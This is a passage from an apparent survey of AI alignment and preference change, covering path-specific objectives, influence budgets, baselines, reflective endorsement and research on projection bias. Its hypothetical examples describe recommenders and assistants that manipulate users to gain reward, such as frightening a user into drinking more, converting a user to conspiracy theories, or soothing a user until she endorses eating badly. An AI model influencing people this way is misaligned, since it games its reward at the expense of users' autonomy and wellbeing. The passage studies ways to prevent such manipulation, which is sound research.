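They divide the situation into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part is delicate if designers can't easily say what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's preferences would usually be delicate, while the range of programmes she can find would not. A causal influence diagram then represents the system's action, both parts of the situation and the reward as points, with an arrow from each point to whatever it directly affects. The action can reach the reward by several routes:

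- action → S → reward, as when the system helps the user find better programmes
- action → Z → reward, as when it gives her tastes that are easier to satisfy
- action → Z → S → reward, as when it frightens Charlie into drinking more
- action → S → Z → reward, as when a wider choice of programmes gradually changes her tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over Z if it could use Z as a means to more reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this in terms of whether it would matter to the system if it could choose its effect on Z separately from its other effects. Such an incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the action through Z to the reward, so the remedy is to cut the arrows into Z from the action and from S. Z still affects the reward, but the calculation no longer includes any effect of the system's choices on Z.

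To score a possible action, the designer does three things:

1. Choose a default action and work out how the person's preferences would develop after it.
2. Simulate the possible action, letting it affect everything else as it normally would, but keeping the preferences on the course found in step 1.
3. Add up the rewards.

In symbols, the ordinary total for action a is U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the course that preferences take after a. The path-specific total is U(a, Z_ā), where ā is the default action. Suppose a video app is choosing what to show first, and the default is an ordinary programme:

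| First item | Reward now | Next reward, with her actual tastes | Next reward, with her default tastes | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programme | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Programme that makes her easier to please | 1 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Guide to the search tool | 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

An ordinary optimiser changes the user's tastes. Under the path-specific objective, the app instead shows her the guide, because helping her find better programmes still counts towards it. The objective also removes the incentive for Charlie's assistant to frighten him. If the calculation holds his aim at two, he drinks one unit whatever the assistant does.

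The method doesn't help Derek if the assistant can get him to write poetry without first changing what he wants. The calculation then counts the poetry but leaves out the unhappiness that follows.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a system may change people without an incentive to do so. They call a delicate part of the situation stable if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, and suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. Users' tastes in a content feed may be less stable. In their simulation, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives reduced this preference drift without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

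Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence incentives more broadly. On their definition, a system has such an incentive if every best policy changes people's preferences, whether the system uses that change as a means to reward or causes it by accident.

### Forbidding any departure

The strictest design rules out side effects as well. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective maximises the real-time total, but only among policies that satisfy

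P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop).

The system may serve people in any way, as long as their preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This rule protects Bob, Derek and Charlie. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

The rule can prevent a system from doing what every version of the person wants. Without the system, the viewer who prefers documentaries in either mood would watch a quiz show and become excited. A documentary would leave her calm, which departs from the baseline, so the rule requires the system to show her the quiz show first.

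### A budget for influence

Almost any useful system will change people slightly, so a designer might allow some influence and limit the amount. Kanwal and Tran propose this in *Constructive Alignment*, as one of several conditions on a system that is trying to improve a person's well-being. They measure the gap at time t between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

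Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d is a measure of distance. The gap must never exceed a cap, δ_max, and the sum of all the gaps must not exceed a budget, B.

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 represents a user's interest in political videos. The cap is 2 and the budget is 6.

| Week | Interest without the feed | Interest with the feed | Gap | Sum of gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
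| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The gap is within the cap every week, but the sum of the gaps exceeds the budget in week 4, so the feed is not allowed to follow this policy. To stay within the budget, the feed would have to bring her interest back to within 1 point of the baseline that week. The 2 points her interest would have risen without the feed don't count against the budget.

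Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline. A feed could move someone from 2 points above the baseline to 2 points below it in a week, a swing of 4, without breaking the cap. To limit the speed of change, a designer would need to cap how much the difference from the baseline changes from one week to the next.

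A lasting change also uses more of the budget than a brief one. A gap of 2 that disappears after three weeks uses 6 points, which is allowed, while a gap of 1 that never closes exceeds the budget in the seventh week. This suits a designer who worries mostly about permanent effects, but it also restricts good permanent effects, such as those a good teacher often has.

Another problem is that the formula compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate to the far left or the far right, his expected position stays in the middle and the gap is zero. And a limit on each system doesn't limit their combined effect, since ten apps could each move a person 1 point in the same direction.

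### What counts as doing nothing

All these designs need a default, but it isn't obvious what that should be for a system that is already part of daily life. A feed could shut down, list posts by date or show them at random, and people's preferences might develop differently in each case. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a feed's users with people who could see and absorb all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Since no such people exist, the paper uses a random recommender instead. In the clickbait example in their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a recommender based on users' votes would show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

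A random feed has no aim, but it can still change people, as Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed. Switching a system off may change them too, especially if they depend on it.

The baseline's starting date also matters. If a feed has shaped someone's tastes for ten years, a baseline that starts today includes the feed's past effects. Farquhar and colleagues recalculate the baseline from the present situation at each decision. They illustrate this with a robot fetching ice cream. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into a river. A robot with the path-specific objective takes the long route, but if the person has already fallen in, even if the robot knocked them in by accident, it takes the short one. Recalculating the baseline lets a system adapt to events but gives it no reason to undo harm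 it has already caused.

### Estimating the baseline

No one can observe what a user would have wanted without a system she has been using. A company can instead keep a random group of users, called a holdout group, off a system such as a news feed and compare them with everyone else. Suppose 30 per cent of the holdout group take up sport and 50 per cent of the other users do. The feed has raised the share by 20 percentage points, but the company can't tell which of the feed's users who took up sport would have done so anyway. The holdout users also have friends who use the feed, and they read news from publishers who write for it, so the comparison doesn't show what a world without the feed would be like.

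In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to make predictions for individual users, using records of what a feed had offered simulated users and what they had picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history, then uses an assumed rule linking preferences to choices to predict what she will pick next. The designer corrects the model whenever the prediction is wrong. To estimate the baseline, the designer has the model predict what she would pick from a random selection, adds that choice to her history and repeats this for as many steps as needed.

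The predictions are more trustworthy if the records come from many different recommenders, because otherwise the model has to extrapolate how people respond to feeds unlike any in the records. Even then, a company can check only the predicted choices against real people, not the predicted preferences. If the rule linking preferences to choices is wrong, the estimated baseline may be wrong too.

Path-specific objectives are even harder to estimate. An experimenter can show a viewer a programme or withhold it, but can't show it and then observe her with the tastes she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantities needed to estimate these objectives, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. For cases where a designer can't simulate the default policy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using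 a rule for how preferences usually drift, or holding preferences at their present values, which is easy but brings back lock-in.

### When the ordinary course of change is bad

Suppose a teenager would have become a compulsive gambler without an assistant. The natural-shifts objective would have the assistant serve the preferences she would have had as a gambler, and the constrained objective would forbid it to steer her away from gambling. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction, violence or discrimination. The baseline also includes everyone else's influence, so if a betting company's advertisements would have changed her preferences, a system that defers to the baseline would defer to the preferences those advertisements produced.

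Defenders of this view need not claim that people's preferences would develop well without the system. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it may be unethical for designers to rank people's beliefs and preferences at all, and a company allowed to correct bad changes in preferences must first decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper makes the more modest claim that a large departure from the baseline is a reason to investigate a feed, not proof of harm. This is the most defensible use of the baseline because an investigator can approve a departure that helped someone, whereas an optimiser penalised for every departure will avoid the helpful ones too.

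Teaching and therapy raise the same problem, since changing people is often their purpose. Without her AI trainer, Diana would have stayed on the sofa, so a trainer with the natural-shifts objective would judge every nudge by tired Diana's preferences and leave her there. The constrained objective would stop a literature tutor from teaching a pupil to love novels. A path-specific objective is less restrictive if the designer treats only the pupil's preferences as delicate. The tutor then gets credit for improving her reading but not for making her enjoy it, though she may come to enjoy it anyway. Similarly, a therapist would get no credit for ending a client's craving for alcohol, even if that is the main reason the client came.

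Kanwal and Tran respond by choosing a different baseline. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor, so that software could change a pupil about as much as a good teacher would. This is sensible, but the designer must decide which teacher to compare the software with, and that choice largely determines which changes are acceptable.

Defenders could also limit the view to systems that people haven't asked to change them. Someone who hires a tutor or therapist has asked for help in changing, but someone who opens a feed to see friends' photographs has not. This limit would permit teaching and still protect Bob. But the pupil's own wish to change would then justify the tutor's influence, and the baseline would apply only to people who had expressed no such wish.

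## The view that systems should follow preferences people endorse on reflection

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how others may change them. A pupil who asks a tutor to help her love novels has one. Some philosophers and computer scientists think meta-preferences should determine which preferences a system follows. On their view, it should follow a preference if the person endorses it on reflection and acquired it in an acceptable way. This would allow teaching and therapy, and could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Even when she is too tired to move, Diana may want to be someone who exercises, whereas Bob, before he changed, never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist.

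The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he distinguished wanting something from having a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. His willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. Both take the drug, so an assistant that learned only from their purchases would treat them alike and work against what the unwilling addict wants on reflection. Becker and Murphy's theory could not explain why an addict might wish that someone would stop him. For Frankfurt, this wish is a second-order desire that the addict cannot fulfil alone.

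### How a preference came about

A person's approval of a preference is not enough reason to follow it if the approval has the wrong cause. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available without the person noticing. The fox may be content with its new taste, but it acquired that taste because the grapes were out of reach, so anyone who went by its present wants would see no reason to lower the vine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the same worry, that people's preferences may adapt to oppressive conditions.

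Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a better kind of preference change, in which a person works towards a new preference rather than merely ending up with it, as the fox did. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet hear. Her present taste doesn't justify the dull hours of listening, and she doesn't yet have the taste that would. Callard argues that the student can still be rational, because she acts on a partial grasp of a value she is trying to understand fully.

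### Choosing how to value things

Economists have modelled people who partly choose their preferences. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. In each period, a person acts on her present worldview and picks the next one, which may blend several. She has no neutral standpoint from which to pick. She scores each future period by

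(1 − λ) × U(α′, x) + λ × U(α, x),

where α is her worldview now, α′ is the one she would have by then, and x is what she would do. The weight on the anticipated worldview, 1 − λ, is her mindset flexibility. The formula resembles Pettigrew's weighted average, but here the weight describes a personality trait, not how much a self deserves to count.

Suppose a woman can put her career or her family first, and score her working hours accordingly:

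| Worldview | Long hours | Short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Career first | 8 | 2 |
| Family first | 5 | 10 |

If she now puts her career first, keeping that worldview gives her 8 in every period. Switching to the family-first worldview and working short hours gives her 10(1 − λ) + 2λ, or 10 − 8λ, which is more than 8 only if λ is below 0.25. She therefore switches if her flexibility is above 75 per cent. If she starts by putting her family first, she never switches.

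Bernheim and colleagues' proofs imply that if a person would act the same way under every worldview, she adopts whichever one makes that action most pleasant, because the λ term is the same for all of them. This happens at any flexibility above zero, and it is what the fox does. The proofs also imply that if one worldview would make a person happier whatever she did, she moves to it in steps, even when switching all at once looks unattractive from her current worldview.

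People may also refuse a change that would please them because of where it leads. Suppose a strict teetotaller scores staying sober at 5 and drinking at −100, a relaxed teetotaller scores them at 6 and 4, and a keen drinker scores them at 3 and 10. With λ at 0.5, relaxing looks worthwhile to the strict teetotaller by itself, since it scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 5. But once relaxed, she would become a drinker, because that would then score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 instead of 6. By her original strict worldview, a life of drinking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 per period. If she cares enough about the future, she therefore keeps at least part of her strictness for a long time.

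Bernheim and colleagues offer the theory only as a possible explanation of observed behaviour. It is a poor guide to which preference changes deserve respect, because its standard counts a change as an improvement if it makes people easier to please. If the theory is right, users may come to like the only option a company leaves them, without any persuasion.

### Scoring by one privileged set of preferences

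A designer who knew which preferences a person would endorse could score everything by those preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged objective. It replaces θ₀ in the initial objective with θ*, a condition the designer chooses.

If the designer picks Bob's original preferences and the preferences Diana has after exercising, the system leaves Bob alone, even if it is deployed after his conversion, and it nudges Diana. None of the objectives discussed so far does both. But the designer determined these results by choosing θ*. Like the initial objective, the privileged one can lead the system to change people so that they no longer hold the preferences that objective uses, as it would if θ* were Derek's ambition to be a poet.

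One candidate for θ* is what the person would want if better informed. To compute it, a designer would infer the person's wants and beliefs from their behaviour, replace the false beliefs with accurate ones, and work out what the person would then choose. If the university applicant overestimates her chance of getting in, an assistant would use the true figure and might advise her not to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest also modelling how people reason with limited time, so that a system could estimate what they would want after more thought. They consider this only a partial solution, because it does not settle how to treat preference changes that don't come from error, such as the applicant coming to care less about a degree.

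A system could also help people reflect, instead of predicting what they would conclude. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* proposes algorithms as thought partners that bring people closer to the choices they would make on their most considered judgement, given all the information available at the time. It presents this as a way out of a dilemma in behavioural economics. Leaving people alone does little about their mistakes, but nudging everyone in the same direction ignores their differences. Such an assistant might tell the applicant the admission rate and ask how much a rejection would trouble her. She would then reach her own answer, although the assistant's choice of questions could still affect it.

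### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that the legitimacy of a change in someone's values depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. Suppose two people come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts until he hears it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why only one of the changes is objectionable. Ammann suggests that the relevant difference is how far each person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it.

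A listener whose feed fills with jazz videos until he is obsessed falls in between. No one coerced him, but he never set out to change, and compulsive viewing may make it hard to stop. A designer applying Ammann's test would ask whether users began the change themselves, and whether those who try to turn back succeed. But the ability to turn back can't be strictly necessary, because Alice herself chose to give it up when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests.

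Ammann also wants systems not to prevent legitimate change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains a simple model of how an assistant could prevent it just by relying on an old estimate of its user's values. At each step, experience moves a person's values part of the way towards those that suit her circumstances, while her assistant pulls them part of the way back towards its stored estimate.

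Suppose her values and the estimate start at 0, her new circumstances call for 10, and the two fractions are 20 and 30 per cent. If the assistant never updates its estimate, her values stop at 4, where the pull of experience towards 10 (0.2 × 6 = 1.2) equals the assistant's pull back towards 0 (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). If it does update, the estimate follows her values and they eventually reach 10. The model shows what would happen if assistants exerted this pull, but it assumes that they do.

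### Replacing preferences with norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for most ambitious systems. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and these preferences vary with the setting and over time. When a person's preferences conflict, designers cannot tell from the preferences alone which ones a system should match. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want designers to align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

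The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, one that does not assume it knows exactly what someone wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets people's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it refuses to harm others. In Derek's case, this ideal would rule out both pushing him into poetry and talking him out of it. The assistant could instead help him find out what a poet's life is like.

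To train such a system, a designer asks raters whether a response meets the standard, not whether they personally like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much RLHF already works this way, because developers ask raters whether responses are helpful, harmless or truthful. The assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but it uses this to work out how to help.

A system that meets the standard for each task can still have an incentive to influence people. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points for a trivia question and 4 for a tax return. If it adds up its points over many months, it gains by steering users towards trivia. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should compare two histories only if it receives the same instructions at the same times in both. The assistant would then try to do tax returns well but have no reason to discourage users from requesting them. They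 admit that it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

Their approach handles everyday assistance better than a single score does, because it gives a system a way to act when it can't determine which of a person's preferences should count. But the ideal of a good assistant allows only "normatively acceptable" ways of changing someone's values, so whoever sets the standard still has to specify which ways are acceptable.

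### Conditions on how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* tries to turn such judgements into mathematical limits. Besides the budget for influence, it requires that changes leave a person's preferences coherent, that the person endorse the result, that false beliefs not grow, and that the person keep control of their future.

Coherence concerns the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and values. The designer measures how much the layers disagree at each step, as D(θₜ, sₜ), where sₜ covers both the person's situation and their beliefs about it. The condition is

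Σₜ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where γ can make later conflict count for less and ε is the most conflict allowed. One way to measure disagreement is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank differently. Suppose Alice's appetite ranks burger above pasta above salad, while her commitment to her health ranks them the other way round. The layers disagree about all three pairs. If she came to enjoy pasta most, then salad, then burgers, they would disagree about only one. But if she gave up her commitment and ranked meals by appetite alone, they would not disagree at all. The condition therefore favours abandoning an ideal over partly living up to it.

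The endorsement test, like the final objective, is based on the preferences the person has at the end. The designer asks how much the person, judging by those preferences, would rather things had gone differently. The system must keep this dissatisfaction below a limit.

The condition on beliefs applies only to factual matters that influence what a person wants. Suppose Bob gives a false conspiracy theory a 10 per cent chance of being true, and a video would raise this to 60 per cent. If the designer measures error as the square of the probability Bob gives the theory, the video would raise his error from 0.01 to 0.36, so the system is not allowed to show it to him. As written, the condition forbids any expected rise in error, whatever the cause. The system would therefore also have to counteract errors Bob picks up from his friends. This goes far beyond Kanwal and Tran's minimum demand that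 the system not make errors worse.

The last condition, empowerment, is that the less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour policies that preserve the person's ability to shape their own future, including by revising their beliefs and values. This condition is stated without a formula.

The conditions are stronger together than apart, as Bob's conversion shows:

| Condition | What the designer estimates | Whether converting Bob passes |
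|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Conflict between his wants, goals, identity and values | Yes, if all of them change together |
| Endorsement | His dissatisfaction at the end | Yes, because converted Bob approves |
| Accurate beliefs | Errors that affect what he wants | No, if the theories are false and he believes them |
| Empowerment | His ability to shape his own future | Probably not, if he can no longer reconsider |

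### When a system manufactures endorsement

The most serious objection to this view is that a system's influence may itself produce the endorsement. Alice's assistant soothed her until she was content to eat badly. Carroll and colleagues note that Alice endorses this influence afterwards, although she would have found the outcome horrifying beforehand. Appealing to Frankfurt's second-order desires does not solve the problem, because a system that can change what Alice wants to eat may also be able to change what she wants to want.

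A defender of this view could require that people approve of a change both before and after it happens. This would rule out Alice's soothing and Bob's conversion but allow the music student's class, which she chose in order to change. It would also rule out welcome surprises, such as a hobby someone had never thought of trying, unless the person had given general permission for them.

Another possible reply is to tell people how a change came about and see whether they still approve. Sugden still valued being able to buy a cold drink after he learned how the shelf had affected him, so his judgement passed a test like this. Alice might withdraw her approval if she learned that her assistant had calmed her to raise its own score. But the test is weakest when the influence is most thorough. Once converted, Bob may well be grateful to the feed because he thinks it showed him the truth.

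### Who sets the standard

Reflection may not lead to a single answer. *The View from Manywhere* considers someone deciding whether to order a dessert on a rainy day, just after a journal has rejected their paper. They could go by how they feel at the counter, by a kind of bargain with the self they expect to be that afternoon, or by an "enlightened" judgement based on their deepest values. The article argues for the bargain, but its result will probably depend on context too. If the person would choose the salad after reflecting on a sunny day, a system that follows reflective preferences has to decide which day's reflection to use. It could act only where different ways of reflecting agree and otherwise leave the choice to the person, which is close to how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant handles hard choices.

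Someone also has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and critics of paternalism such as Sugden distrust anyone who claims to know a person's real preferences better than the person does. Thoma (2020) notes that opposing paternalism doesn't settle which of a person's attitudes represent their interests. Following the unwilling addict's purchases rather than his wish to quit is also a choice between his attitudes. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, suggests a narrower exception, which is to question a person's judgement only when it rests on a misunderstanding. This does not assume that people have hidden "true" preferences. It would let a designer discount preferences that Bob has because of false beliefs, but not those that Diana has only because she is tired.

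Kanwal and Tran accept that their conditions are normative choices and not the only correct ones. They call the conditions meta-preferences, but the designer imposes them, and a particular user might not share them. Someone might prefer to keep an inner conflict rather than give up either side of it. Asking users how a system may change them would be more faithful to the idea of endorsement. Diana, for example, could decide while rested whether her trainer may nudge her later. But the wording of the question could influence her answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably after reading how many patients survive than after reading how many die, although the probabilities were the same.

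## How well future preferences can be predicted

When Diana decides, while rested, whether to let her trainer nudge her later, she has to guess how much she will mind the nudges when tired and how glad she will be of them afterwards. The home buyer has to guess what she will want in five years, and a feed that follows a no-system baseline has to predict what its users would have come to want without it. Disagreements between the six views are therefore partly about how good such predictions are. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences, no amount of care will make such predictions good enough.

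### Experiences that no one can value in advance

Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about choices such as having a child, going to war or receiving a cochlear implant. An experience is epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul argues that becoming a parent is both, so someone who doesn't know what it is like to be a parent can't rationally decide whether to have a child based on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her.

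The argument concerns one step in calculating expected utility. A woman considering a child can list the possible effects on her relationship and finances and estimate how likely each is, but she must also assign a utility to living through each outcome. As Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct the argument, people normally do this by imagining the outcome from the inside, which she cannot do adequately. She may know what a child would cost, but the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything she does know. Paul allows exceptions, such as an amputation without anaesthetic, which people can know would be terrible without imagining it in detail.

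Several philosophers reply that an unknown utility can be treated like any other uncertainty. Pettigrew calls this the fine-graining response. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, 40 per cent of parents give having children a utility of 2 and the other 60 per cent give it 4. A woman who resembles those parents before they had children can expect a utility of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 from having a child. If she gives a childless life a utility of 3, she should have a child.

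The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that other people's scores are not on her scale, so their 4 may not be worth more than her 3. She could avoid the comparison by assigning probabilities to her own guesses, but she would then need other evidence for those guesses.

Paul replies to the fine-graining response that averages are too coarse to show how a particular woman would find parenthood. She also argues that choosing by them would not be authentic, because an authentic choice draws on experience or imagination of the outcomes. She suggests that the woman instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become, whatever the answer. Similarly, someone may want to find out how durian tastes without predicting that it will taste good.

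Strohmaier and Messerli point out that deciding by this wish for discovery does not involve imagining the outcomes either, so the decision is not authentic by Paul's own definition. Paul's answer also does not undermine the woman's estimate, which may be rough, but decision theory normally works with rough estimates. *Expecting the Unexpected* makes a similar complaint, that Paul's later argument challenges decision theory only through problems the theory already had.

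Sometimes a person can choose well without knowing what the experience will be like. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a method by Kevin Reuter and Messerli in which a woman deciding whether to have a child assigns weights to her reasons. Suppose her partner's wishes get 40 per cent of the weight, money 35 per cent and the experience itself 25 per cent. Her partner wants a child, and the financial reasons are evenly balanced, so each option gets half their weight. Before she considers the experience, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425.

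Reuter and Messerli surveyed people about such choices and found that they generally gave the experience too little weight for it to prevent a decision. Vladimir Chituc and colleagues replicated the order in which people ranked their reasons, but they think people give the experience little weight because it is hard to evaluate, not because it matters little to them. If so, the 25 per cent results partly from the ignorance that Paul describes.

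Some evidence also bears on whether imagination fails in the way she claims. In a review of earlier studies, Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for others. This counts against treating parenthood as a special case, at least if the woman is trying to predict her happiness. But similar error rates could also mean that people predict badly in both cases.

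### Predicting next week's tastes

In *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992), participants predicted how their liking for things such as ice cream would change with repeated consumption, and then consumed them repeatedly. Their predictions bore little relation to the actual changes.

People who plan several helpings in advance tend to ask for more variety than they will want. *Is variety the spice of life?* discusses the explanation that they imagine the helpings closer together than they will be, and so expect to tire of a favourite sooner than they will. In 1995 Daniel Read and George Loewenstein reduced this error just by drawing people's attention to the gap between helpings.

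In *Certainty and Overconfidence in Future Preferences for Food*, Thunström, Nordström and Shogren (2015) compared how accurately people predicted their snack choices with how confident they were. They offered 62 people in Stockholm the same 13 snacks in three consecutive weeks. In the first week, participants picked two snacks for that day and predicted which two they would pick in each of the next two weeks. They said they were around 80 per cent certain of their predictions, but only 45 per cent of them correctly predicted both snacks for the second week, and 44 per cent for the third.

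A random guess would pick the right pair once in 78 tries, so the participants knew a good deal about their tastes, though less than they believed. Their mistakes may not have mattered much to them. Of the 49 who at first offered nothing for the right to change their third-week snacks, only 7 offered something when the day came.

### Projection bias

A more systematic error appears when people are in one state and have to predict another. In a 1998 experiment by Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, reported in *Predicting Hunger*, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose when hungry and some just after lunch, and some would receive the snack at a hungry time of day and some at a full one. These percentages chose an unhealthy snack:

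| State when choosing | Hungry when the snack arrives | Full when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Full | 56 | 26 |

Suppose that 78 and 26 per cent, the figures where the two states match, show what people really want when hungry and when full. The workers who chose when full knew that hunger would make unhealthy snacks more attractive, since 56 per cent chose one for a time when they would be hungry and only 26 per cent for a time when they would be full. But they underestimated the effect, since 56 per cent is less than the 78 per cent who chose one when hungry.

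Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this error projection bias. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s. A person now in state s′ who tries to predict that utility arrives at

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′).

Her predicted utility is a mix of the utility she will actually get and the utility she would get in her present state. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if α is 1, she expects her tastes not to change. The formula is for utilities, but applying it directly to the percentages in the table would give an α of about 0.42 for the workers who chose when full and 0.31 for those who chose when hungry.

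Errors of this size could lead the home buyer to make the wrong choice. Suppose she is right that she has a 70 per cent chance of coming to prefer the country, but she underestimates how much her preferences would change. With α at 0.4, she predicts that her changed self would score the flat at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, but the true score is 3. She predicts a score of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 for the house, but the true score is 9.

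| α | Predicted value of the flat | Predicted value of the house | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 7.5 | House |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 6.8 | House |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 6.1 | Flat |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Flat |

She makes the wrong purchase once α exceeds about 0.29, and it costs her an expected 2.4 points.

Loewenstein and colleagues find the same pattern in slower changes. People without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would score 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients scored their own lives at 0.56. The two groups might have used the scale differently, but another study spent a year following individual patients who were waiting for a kidney transplant. Those who received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't receive one reported a higher quality of life. Noise may be an exception to the rule that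 people get the direction right, because they seem to expect to get used to it, but it tends to irritate them more.

The theory also covers a case that Becker and Murphy leave out, since their rational addicts correctly foresee how a habit will change them. A stressed student with projection bias may start smoking and plan to stop when she graduates, because she underestimates how much she will want cigarettes by then. She can therefore end up with a habit she would have avoided if she had predicted that desire accurately, and she then has good reason to wish someone had stopped her.

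### Coats, cars and the weather

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and surveys, but Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the error in real purchases of cold-weather clothing and equipment. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it on milder days, and so be more likely to return it. They estimate that when the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability of a return is 3.95 per cent higher.

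That is a small effect for a large drop in temperature. But returns include only the mistakes that bother people enough to send the item back, and a coat is useful again the next time it gets cold.

The weather at the time can affect even large purchases such as cars and houses. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes work by Meghan Busse and colleagues, who had data from about a fifth of US new-car dealerships. Car buyers were more likely to choose a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm, and house buyers paid more for a swimming pool in hot weather than in cold. Both groups had lived through many winters and summers, so experiencing a change does not by itself teach people to allow for it.

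### The end-of-history illusion

People may also expect too little change over decades. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how they had changed over the past ten years and others how they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change in their personalities, values and favourite foods and music than people ten years younger expected. The psychologists named this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have only just finished changing.

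Critics note that the studies compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and that the older group might misremember how they used to be. The psychologists had partly anticipated the second problem. They asked about favourites because people should remember those better than traits, and they checked the personality results against earlier data on how much people actually change.

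A criticism that is harder to answer concerns how the questions were asked. A woman who rates the importance of tradition at 5 may think it equally likely that in ten years she will rate it at 3 or at 7. Her best single prediction is 5, although she is sure that she will change. The questions about favourites avoid this problem by asking only whether an answer would change, but they have another. Someone who gives each of ten favourites a 40 per cent chance of changing should say "no" ten times, because "no" is more likely each time, even though she expects four changes in total. Some of the gap may come from asking for a yes or no when people had a probability in mind. Someone choosing a home can use the probability, so the illusion may threaten the forecasting view less than it first appears to.

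### Prediction by systems

A system has no appetite of its own to project onto a user, but the choices it has on record are less stable than a designer might hope. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how stable people's moral judgements are. In each of five sessions, about two days apart on average, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as the years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them and how much they drank. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

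Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the facts favoured different answers. Even a system that has learned a person's usual answer and always predicts it will be wrong as often as the person departs from it.

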